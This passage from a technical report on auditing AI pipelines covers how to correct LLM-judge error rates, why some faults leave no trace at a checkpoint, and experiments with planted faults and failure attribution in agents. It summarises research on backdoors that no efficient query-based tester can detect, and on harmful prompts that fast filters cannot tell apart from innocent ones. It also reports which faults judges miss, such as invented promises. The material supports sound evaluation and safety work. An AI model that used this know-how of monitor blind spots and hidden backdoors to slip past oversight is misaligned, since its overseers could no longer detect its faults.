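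More tests of the same kind would help little. Even 3,000 questions from the same staff would miss the problem 55% of the time, whereas 20 questions chosen at random from those real residents ask would find it 99% of the time.

Srivastava analyses this situation by comparing two systems that behave identically except on one type of input, which is rare in testing and common in use. If no such input comes up, the auditor gets the same answers from both. In the council's case, the faulty assistant would look exactly like a flawless one. Their true failure rates are 20% and 0%, so any rate the auditor publishes must be at least 10 percentage points wrong for one of them. Srivastava proves a general version:

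Expected error in the worse case ≥ (δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

In this formula, δ is the share of the troublesome inputs in real use, ε is their share in testing, m is the number of tests, and L is the difference in average loss between those inputs and the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the council, the bound is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 4 × 0.94, or 4.7 percentage points. It is conservative, but it holds for every way of turning the test results into an estimate. Srivastava's own example is a self-driving car that testers rarely drive in snow but a customer buys in a snowy region.

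An auditor who knows which groups of users exist and how much of the traffic each one generates can simply test each group separately and weight the results by its share. That information usually comes from logs of real use, which a query-only auditor seldom has, so they must guess what people ask.

Hostile prompts written by experts normally produce a higher failure rate than ordinary questions do. They are a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting percentage doesn't measure how often the service fails in ordinary use.

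An auditor can also choose each query based on earlier answers, for instance by asking ten more questions about pensions after one odd reply. This helps when failures cluster, but Srivastava shows that it need not help in the worst case. If a share ε of all inputs fail and these are scattered unpredictably, m queries have at most an m × ε chance of finding one, however the auditor picks them. Most ordinary faults are probably not scattered like that, and Srivastava leaves open how much choosing queries this way helps find them.

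Test results may also not be independent. If a set of 300 prompts consists of 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the assistant gets all ten wordings right or wrong together, the auditor has in effect run only 30 tests. A result with no failures then excludes only failure rates above 9.5%. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated a related mistake by testing eight equally good systems on 400 tasks each, ten from each of 40 software projects. When they treated all 400 tasks as independent, they wrongly found differences between systems in 18.8% of simulated trials. Allowing for similarities within a project reduced this to 3.5%.

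### Correcting the reported rate

So far the auditor has recognised every wrong answer. A real checker flags a failure with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and an acceptable output with a probability of one minus its specificity. Adding the two groups gives:

Reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

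True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the council's LLM judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.93. The true error rate is then (0.12 + 0.93 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.78, or 6.4%, so the reported rate is nearly double the true one.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 545 | 96 | 641 |
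| Acceptable answers | 655 | 8,704 | 9,359 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Only 545 of the 1,200 flagged answers are real failures, so the flags have a precision of 45%. A council employee who checked only the flagged answers would spend more than half the time on answers with nothing wrong, and would miss the 96 bad answers that the judge passed.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. That paper counts a correct answer as "positive", while this report counts a failure as positive, so the paper's sensitivity is this report's specificity and vice versa. Using numbers from one convention in the other's formula will give a wrong answer that may look plausible.

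A checker's errors can make a system look worse or better than it is, depending on the true failure rate. The council's judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 32% and understates it above that. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones makes a system look better than it is when fewer than 75% of its answers are right, and worse when more are. Errors also distort comparisons. The council's judge shrinks every difference to 0.78 of its true size, so a real improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 7.8. If two developers use different judges, part of the gap between their scores may come from the judges.

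The factor 0.78 is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and it measures how well the verdicts distinguish bad outputs from good ones. When the factor is zero, the checker flags good and bad outputs at the same rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case from its method because such verdicts carry no information about failures. For example, a judge that flagged 7% of all outputs at random would have a factor of zero, although its specificity of 0.93 might look good in a report. The correction divides by this factor, so a small factor magnifies every error in the inputs.

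The formula can also produce a negative rate. If the council's judge flagged only 5% of answers, the result would be −2.6%. A small negative value may be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues round such values up to zero. A large negative value means the assumed specificity is wrong for these outputs.

### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

As a system improves, the same judge becomes less useful for finding its remaining failures. In the table, sensitivity stays at 0.85 and specificity at 0.93, and only the true failure rate changes.

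| True failure rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.6% | 75% |
| 6.4% | 12.0% | 45% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 7.1% | 1.2% |

If a judge wrongly rejects 7% of acceptable answers, the reported failure rate is 7% even for a system that never fails. Reducing a system's true failure rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore barely changes the reported rate, since nearly all the flags are on acceptable answers.

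When failures are rare, the share of flags that are real depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. At a true failure rate of 1%, raising sensitivity from 0.85 to 1 would increase that share from 11% to 13%. Raising specificity from 0.93 to 0.99 instead would increase it to 46%.

The judge's errors also affect hard gates. Given 300 right answers, the council's judge would flag about 21 of them, so a gate that allows no flags would block even a perfect assistant. The council's staff could review the flags and discard the false ones, but they would still not see the failures that the judge passed. A clean result on 300 answers would therefore exclude failure rates above 1.2% instead of 1.0%.

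### Estimating the judge's error rates

The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the auditor usually has to estimate. The standard method is calibration, in which people label a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded. If the judge flagged 85 of the 100 failures they found, its estimated sensitivity is 0.85. If it passed 93 of 100 acceptable outputs, its estimated specificity is 0.93. Both estimates are uncertain, so the corrected rate is too.

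Lee and colleagues, who circulated their method in 2025 and published it in 2026, combine the sources of uncertainty into one confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments and counting failures as positives, the variance of the corrected rate is:

Variance = [r(1 − r) ÷ n + t² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ f + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ a] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *r* is the reported rate, *t* the corrected rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The judge graded *n* outputs, and people labelled *f* outputs as failures and *a* as acceptable. The 95% interval is *t* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

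With 10,000 answers graded by the judge and human labels for 100 failures and 100 acceptable answers, the council's estimate of 6.4% has a margin of 6.1 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 12.5%. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so running the judge on another 10,000 answers would hardly help. Splitting the 200 human labels into 20 failures and 180 acceptable answers would reduce the margin to 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

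Using a judge sometimes makes the estimated failure rate less precise. Suppose staff label 500 randomly chosen answers and find 32 failures. These labels alone give a failure rate of 6.4% with a margin of error of 2.1 points. If the auditor instead uses them to calibrate the judge and corrects its 10,000 verdicts, the margin grows to 3.1 points, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than the larger sample removes. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which an imperfect judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone, and an inaccurate judge often doesn't meet them.

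Their method tests only whether the failure rate is below a set limit. They convert the limit into the rate the judge would report if the system were exactly at it, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. If the council will accept at most 10% wrong answers, the converted limit is 0.07 + 0.78 × 0.10, or 14.8%. The reported 12% is below that, but with 100 labels of each kind and a 5% risk of approving a system that should fail, the margin is 3.9 points. The judge would have to report less than 10.9%, so the assistant fails. With 1,000 labelled acceptable answers instead of 100, the council can estimate the judge's error rate on acceptable answers more precisely, so the threshold rises to 13.3% and the same assistant passes. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, Feng and colleagues found that every practical method did noticeably worse than an ideal one given the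 judge's error rates in advance.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where human labels are scarce. With only a few labels, estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity can be implausible by chance. The paper's estimator calculates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the labels. This makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if a range is wrong. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the estimator also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

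### When the error rates don't carry over

An auditor who has calibrated a judge on one system will want to use it on the next. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased if the new system differs only in how often it fails. The correction is no longer unbiased if the new system's outputs are harder or easier to judge.

Ameur and colleagues worked out the resulting error in November 2026. They study agents, where the judge has to read a whole series of actions. Suppose the judge's error rates come from one agent, and the auditor uses them to correct the score of another. With enough data, the corrected failure rate will be wrong by:

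Bias = [t × (new Se − old Se) + (1 − t) × (old Sp − new Sp)] ÷ (old Se + old Sp − 1)

Suppose a second council has an assistant with the same true failure rate of 6.4%, but it writes longer answers, on which the judge's specificity is 0.88 instead of 0.93. If the correction still uses 0.93, it overstates the failure rate by 0.936 × 0.05 ÷ 0.78, or 6 percentage points, giving 12.4%. The second assistant then looks about twice as bad as the first, although they are equally good. This can happen even when the assistant's identity is hidden from the judge.

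Such large changes seem to occur. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three LLM judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. They didn't rerun that analysis, and it doesn't establish that length itself caused the drop.

The paper's main test is semi-synthetic and compares four agents in 250 simulated repetitions. It gave the usual correction an advantage by supplying the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data. The correction was still wrong by as much as 24.5 points for one agent, and it never put all four in the right order. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. Real agents might differ less from one another than these did, so the size of the error may not be typical, but the formula does not depend on the simulation.

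The remedy they recommend is to have people check a random sample of the system under test. In its simplest form, staff review 500 of the second council's 10,000 answers. The formula for combining their labels with the judge's verdicts is:

Failure rate = share flagged × share of flags that are real + share passed × share of passes that are failures

For the first council's figures, a typical sample would contain 60 flagged answers, including 27 real failures, and 440 passed answers, including five failures. The estimated failure rate is 12% × 27/60 + 88% × 5/440, or 6.4%, with a margin of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 points from the labels alone. The method needs no error rates from any other system. The auditor can review doubtful cases more often, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and the calculation accounts for it. In the four-agent test, random human audits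 kept the bias below 0.3 points. The method assumes that the human labels are correct, but some will be wrong.

If nobody can label the new system's outputs, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting a range. In one of their examples, 20% of an agent's work was unlike anything in the calibration data, so its success rate could lie anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. An estimate that assumed the judge was as accurate on all tasks as on short ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

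They also simulated auditors who recalculate a 95% interval after every case and can stop when they like the result. Over 3,000 cases, ordinary intervals contained the true value after every case in only 53.5% of trials. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance avoids the problem.

### Two checkpoints in series

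A pipeline can have several checkpoints, and a failure that passes one may be stopped by the next. Suppose each of two checkpoints catches 80% of failures. If they miss failures independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and together they catch 96%. In general:

Combined sensitivity = first sensitivity + (1 − first sensitivity) × share of the first's misses that the second catches

If two checkpoints each catch 80% of failures and their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first missed, and together they catch 96%. Two checkpoints that struggle with the same cases will do worse. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the combination catches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%. The second can still have an overall sensitivity of 80% if it catches 92.5% of the failures that the first caught. Testing each checkpoint separately would therefore give 80% for both, whether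 the pipeline misses 4% of failures or 14%. To distinguish these cases, the auditor has to send the same failures through both checkpoints and count those that neither flags.

Shared blind spots are likely when both checkers are LLM judges. Ameur and colleagues cite data in which three judges' verdicts were clearly related even among cases with the same true outcome and similar length, though two of the judges used the same underlying model. A rule that compares dates with a source document and an LLM judge that checks tone probably share fewer blind spots, so a mixed pair may catch more failures than two strong LLM judges.

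Adding a second checkpoint also increases false alarms. If each checkpoint independently blocks 7% of acceptable answers, the pair blocks 13.5%. Blocking only the answers that both checkpoints flag would cut false alarms to 0.5%, but it would also cut the share of failures caught from 96% to 64%.

Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict is cheaper but has a similar weakness. It makes the judge more consistent, even on cases it usually gets wrong. If the judge is right 80% of the time on a particular case, a majority of three independent runs is right 90% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

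Agreement between judges can sometimes replace human labels. If three judges make independent mistakes and each does better than chance, an auditor can work out the failure rate from how often they agree. Two judges are not enough, because many combinations of error rates fit the same results. The method depends heavily on independence. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, its average error rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more alike, while random human labels on 10% of cases kept the error at or below 1 point.

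### Faults that leave no trace at the checkpoint

A checkpoint cannot detect some failures, however good its checker. The checker's verdict depends on x, which is everything the checkpoint captures, and perhaps on some randomness of its own, as when an LLM judge gives different verdicts on the same x in different runs. If a sound system and a faulty one produce the same x in response to a request, the checker receives the same input from both, and its randomness does not depend on which system produced it. The checker must therefore flag both with the same probability.

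On such cases, sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, so sensitivity and specificity add up to one and the correction formula divides by zero. Using a larger judge, a better-written criterion or a panel of human experts would not change this if the judge or the experts still read only x.

The housing assistant that gave the right savings limit without finding the right page is an example, if x is only the answer.

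A fault often changes the captured data in only some of the requests it affects. If it changes the data in 5% of them, the probability of a flag on those requests can differ by at most 5 percentage points between the faulty system and the sound one. A checker that flags 7% of the sound system's outputs on those requests can therefore flag at most 12% of the faulty system's.

An auditor with query-only access is in effect a checker whose input is the full list of questions and answers. If none of the questions triggers the fault, a faulty system and a sound one produce the same list, so the auditor has to reach the same conclusion about both.

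### What cryptography rules out

Cryptographers have proved that searching for the question that would expose deliberately hidden behaviour can be hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier has planted a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly. The bank can test the classifier on as many applications as it likes and will find it as accurate as one without a backdoor.

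Their theorem shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that an efficient tester with query access to both the original and backdoored versions has only a negligible probability of finding even one input on which they differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most online security does. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the minimal assumption that one-way functions exist is enough for planting backdoors that queries can't detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

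Srivastava proves a related result for the case where the secret is in the system's surroundings rather than with its trainer. The system misbehaves on every input in real use, yet an efficient auditor without the secret can do no better than guess whether it is safe. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that some one-way functions can be reversed with a secret key. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the auditor can compute the function the system uses.

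Filters face similar limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof relies on one-way functions and on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve but only after a set amount of computation. The theorem does not cover filters with as much computing power as the model, but operators prefer small filters because large ones are slow and expensive.

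Their theorem on output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm is itself hard to assess. The researchers assume a measure of long-term harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far more computation than either has. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The theorem has little bearing on a rule that looks for bank card numbers, since anyone can check whether a number is there.

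All these theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common or that any particular system is one. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the filtering paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but point out that attacks in cryptography that once looked artificial have later caused real losses. The 2025 paper also includes variants in which the model cooperates with the attacker. These defeat every efficient filter, however fast the model, and require only one-way functions or public-key encryption. None of this makes testing pointless for a council worried about wrong deadlines, but it does mean that a bank that distrusts its supplier cannot prove the absence of a backdoor with any number of clean tests.

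Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals. That would help in many cases, but not all. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under stronger assumptions, that for certain training methods a backdoor can escape an efficient examiner who has the model's full description and its training data. They suggest looking for defences that don't depend on detection, such as having the supplier prove that it carried out the training correctly. For the backdoors in their examples, that proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the supplier could hide a backdoor in them while following every other step honestly.

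## Experiments that plant faults inside a pipeline

Researchers can measure what a checkpoint catches by planting a fault themselves. They take a correct run, make one known change at one stage, rerun the later stages, and record which checkpoints flag a problem. In the housing example, an auditor could take the correct run for the resident with £9,000, replace the retrieved passage with one that gives a savings limit of £8,000, and have the model write a new draft. A checkpoint that compares passages with the council's rules should catch this fault, but one that compares the draft with the passages should not, because the draft agrees with the false passage.

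*TRACE* (2026) plants a similar fault in a payment system. An instruction file gives $50,000 as the limit for routine invoices, although company policy sets it at $25,000. The expected result is that a $45,000 invoice goes to accounts payable instead of procurement, and that later steps ignore two fields showing that procurement still has to approve it.

Software engineers have used deliberate defects to test their checks for about half a century. An auditor who plants a fault knows exactly where it is without paying anyone to label it, and can compare each faulty run with a correct one. But the comparison works only if nothing else changes between the two runs. In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) ran the same requests repeatedly through one of the production pipelines they studied, with the models set to give the most repeatable output. Something in the pipeline still differed in 92.4%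 of comparisons. An auditor should therefore rerun the unaltered version too, as with the CVs in a bias test.

### A support desk with six kinds of fault

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a customer-support desk that handles refund requests. A fixed script plays the agent, which verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. The simulated desk will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. Mohammadi used 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the final reply unchanged.

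Two of the judges used the same language model, Qwen2.5 14B. One read only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other read every step and had instructions to check each one against the written procedure.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Its paired discrimination | Flagged by step-checking judge | Its paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
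| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

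The reply-only judge appeared to catch 34% to 76% of the first four faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. In all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare, it gave the faulty run and the matching correct run the same verdict, as expected when a judge receives the same input twice. How often it flagged a run depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only in runs that end in a refund, so the judge seemed better at finding them.

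Paired discrimination removes this effect:

Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

This is the factor from the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, except that the specificity comes from the matching correct runs. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two runs apart scores 0. If a type of request is easier or looks more suspicious, that affects both runs in the pair, so the effect cancels out.

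Sorting faults by their consequences does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was only +0.39 for faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as an incorrect refund, and +0.05 for those that didn't, and all of that came from the two faults that change the reply. The judge flagged 84% of the first group and 45% of the second, but these rates overstate how well it detects serious errors.

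The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, though, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, as few as 55% of its flags could mark actual faults.

The judge did much worse on invented promises, missing 41 of 50. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the records show no subscription. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run with 92% confidence. Mohammadi used only four invented sentences. The judge caught a promised voucher all eight times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the judge did not help. The vote missed 42 promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three runs had raised a flag.

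In October 2026, Mohammadi tested whether the step-checking judge did better because of its access to the steps or its instructions to check them. When the model was given only the reply, instructions to check each step did not enable it to detect the four hidden faults. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on those faults was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was told to check the steps. Under the reply-only instructions, it still flagged every wrong amount and every skipped eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. An auditor who gives a judge the full trace must therefore also tell it what to look for.

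### Which results depend on the model

The zeros in the table follow from the proof about faults that leave no trace at a checkpoint, so they would hold for any judge that reads only the request and the reply. The other figures come from one simulated desk and small models from 2024. With a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge flagged 20% to 26% of the hidden faults instead of 34% to 76%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step. Its sensitivity was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about −0.01.

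A similar experiment with a much stronger model shows which findings carry over. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) planted 13 kinds of fault in runs of a personal-assistant agent, producing 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs. All the judges used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but differed in what they could read and how they worked. One judge, Sauron, is the researchers' own system.

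| Judge | What it reads besides the final response | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Autorubric with trace | The full trace | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf | The final state of the files and data | 52% | 43% | +0.09 |
| Gandalf with trace | The final state and the full trace | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Sauron | Selected parts of both | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |

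Without the trace, a frontier model did little better than Mohammadi's small one, since many of the planted faults are visible only in the trace. Reading the steps therefore seems to help models generally, but trouble detecting invented promises is probably less widespread. Sauron missed about 3% of the 637 faults, or about 19. Even if all of those had been fabricated claims, it would have caught more than half of the 49 pairs of that kind.

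Even with access to the trace, Autorubric did badly on faults in which the agent's claims contradicted the final state of the data. It scored −0.94, meaning it flagged nearly all the clean runs and almost none of the faulty ones. Sauron scored 0.90 on the same faults. It looks up specific records and has a separate checker compare each finding with its source before using it in a verdict. Removing Sauron's access to the trace reduced its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, by 0.15, while removing the separate checks reduced it by only 0.03. Scale AI, which built Sauron, ran these tests, and the planted-fault runs all come from one agent, so other systems may give different results.

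### Damaged evidence in a pipeline of three stages

A pipeline may contain its own checkpoints, and planted faults can show whether later stages repair the damage that earlier ones find. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 60 cases derived from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case had four versions: clean evidence, a summary that lost details, evidence with parts missing, and evidence containing contradictions. The language model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited its decision, and then handled any escalation. Of the 720 calls, 713 produced usable records.

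A format checker tested whether every output was properly structured and contained the required fields. The table gives the share that passed.

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Summary with lost details | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Contradictory | 79% | 88% | 63% |

Damaging the evidence raised the format check's pass rate in all nine comparisons with clean evidence, although the three increases for missing parts could be due to chance. The share of outputs that counted as successful fell to zero at every stage, from between 42% and 52%. An operator who monitored only the format would have thought the pipeline was improving. Rahman doesn't establish why the format improved, but it may be because a summary gives the model less to fit into the required structure. The clean version also left a lot of room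 for improvement, since about half its outputs failed the format check.

Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage detected the damage in all 141 cases, but the escalation stage repaired none of the 112 it handled. In six of the 141, the audit gave false assurance despite detecting the damage. A council that adds an automatic audit to its housing assistant should therefore decide what happens after a warning, such as another search or a referral to staff. Rahman did not test an escalation stage with either option.

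The labels are a serious weakness, because they come from the model's own outputs. An output counted as successful only if it passed the format check and the model rated it valid. A correct refusal to rely on incomplete evidence might therefore count as a failure, which would make the drop to zero look worse than it was. The detection figure covers only damaged cases, so it could be inflated in the same way as the recall of Mohammadi's reply-only judge. The experiment also used only one model and one run. It gives good support for the claim that format checks can miss damaged evidence, but only weak support for estimates of how often pipelines detect or repair the damage.

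### Tracing a failure back to a stage

An auditor usually starts with a bad answer and has to find the stage that caused it. One approach is to disturb the pipeline many times and record which stages react.

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, apply perturbation testing to every stage, comparing its output for the altered input with its output for the original. A test fails if any stage changes by more than its permitted amount, and each stage receives a score:

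Failure contribution = failed tests in which the stage changed too much ÷ all failed tests

Suppose the council's auditor rewords 100 questions and 20 tests fail. Retrieval changed too much in 16 of the failed tests and the model's draft changed too much in 8, including 4 tests where both did. Their scores are 0.8 (16/20) and 0.4 (8/20). Dividing each score by their total of 1.2 gives retrieval 67% of the blame and the model 33%.

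The main test used a railway inspection system in which a detector looks for objects such as signals and speed signs, then sends them to specialised classifiers. Chowdhury and D'Souza added fog, blur and other damage to the images. The method gave the detector the highest score for every type of damage. In fog, for example, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the signal classifier 0.10. Under the method's formula, the scores for each type of damage should add up to 1, but the published totals range from 0.10 to 1.05, so it is unclear exactly what the scores measure. In a simpler test on three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points.

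Neither test involved a language model, and Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, not proof of cause. If a poor search leads the model to write a different answer, both stages change and the method attributes the fault to both. Like any perturbation test, it also misses a mistake that a stage makes both with and without the perturbation.

Nilayam and Nayak measure how a change grows or shrinks as it moves along the pipeline. Their sensitivity score is the size of the change in a later stage's output divided by the size of the change in an earlier stage's output. If the wording of a search query changes by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the retrieved documents change by 0.6, the sensitivity is 3. They tested two production pipelines for enterprise assistants and one public question-answering pipeline, using more than 8,200 traces.

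In one production pipeline, changes in a planning model's output grew to about nine times their original size by the component that ranks search results, then shrank to about a third of that size by the final answer. The public pipeline was similar, with a sensitivity of 3.2 between the first and second search queries but 0.28 between the last search and the answer. An auditor who compared only final answers could easily miss large changes in the search.

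In the other production pipeline, most changes shrank between query rewriting and retrieval, with a median sensitivity of 0.65. A few grew several times larger and raised the mean to 1.13, which on its own would wrongly suggest that changes usually grow slightly. A small change can also send a request down a different path. On a set of requests close to such decision points, replacing the rewritten query changed the path in 37.5% of tests, and changing the label for the type of message did so in 36.5%. The rates are similar, but the first change acted through retrieval and the second directly through the planning stage, so they would need different fixes.

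Both methods measure change, which may be harmless or even an improvement. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) measures answer quality instead. It swaps components in every possible combination, grades the answers and uses a statistical model to estimate how much each component matters. An auditor can do this without reading what passes between the stages, if the operator allows the swaps.

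Lukassen and colleagues tested 18 configurations, which combined three search settings, three language models and a dummy component whose two settings did nothing. Each configuration answered the same 50 questions, and an LLM judge graded the 900 answers from 0 to 2. The average grade was 0.75 with no search, 1.48 with an ordinary search and 1.71 when a model reordered the search results. As expected, the dummy component had no significant effect. When the researchers shuffled the grades at random 500 times, the method reported false effects 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Two people also regraded 61 answers, and their grades agreed closely with the judge's.

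Testing the combinations showed that search helped the smallest model more than the largest. Adding the best search raised the smallest model's average from 0.36 to 1.59, but the largest model's only from 1.13 to 1.78. Changing one component at a time could miss this difference, since a team that tested search only with the largest model would underestimate how much it helps a smaller one. Each configuration answered each question only once, so the experiment did not measure how much a configuration's answers vary from run to run. The method shows which component matters most on average, but the council can't use it to find which stage gave a particular resident the wrong deadline.

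### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution tries to identify the step that caused a single run to fail, using the trace of that run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the share of failures for which the attribution system identifies the right step. When several agents work together, agent accuracy requires identifying only the right agent, which is easier because each agent may take many steps.

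Most of this work builds on two benchmarks from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL. Who&When contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Its original paper reported 25.5% accuracy at identifying the faulty step on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. TRAIL contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Some traces come from a research agent answering GAIA benchmark questions, and the rest from an agent fixing software in SWE-bench. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes the software traces as markedly longer.

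Results have improved since then, but locating errors remains difficult. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on TRAIL with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sauron located 73% of the errors in the GAIA traces and 43% in the software traces, while TRAIL's own judge, using the same model, located 55% and 21%. When Sauron also had to identify the type of error correctly, its scores fell to 44% and 10%. On a different set of long traces, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 34.1% in finding the critical step, compared with 25.7% for simply asking the same model.

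On some other data, a method can score highly with little understanding of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that act as airline and retail customer-service staff. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. It scored well because most of these agents failed by giving up while the task was still possible. No single step had ruined the task in those runs, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures from every point, only 66 (11.1%) had a step after which success was impossible. On those 66, the rule was right about as often as a random guess.

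They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the content. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems clearly outperform it on other data. Traverse, a benchmark introduced in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), addresses the problem by using natural failures in which the first mistake has no predictable position. It also includes correct runs, so a system that always reports a mistake loses points.

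Naagarajan and Streif also compared evidence from outside the model with evidence from inside it. A score based on the agent's activations ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Counting the steps in each run reached 72%, comparing the run's text with that of successful runs reached 55%, and an LLM judge reached 43%. The judge was an older model, Mistral 24B, so a current one might do better. An auditor with pipeline access could at least count steps with almost no extra work.

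### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made each one by planting an error in a successful run and kept it only if the run then failed. This method gives firm evidence that the planted error caused the failure, but it excludes errors the agent recovers from and failures that build up over several steps.

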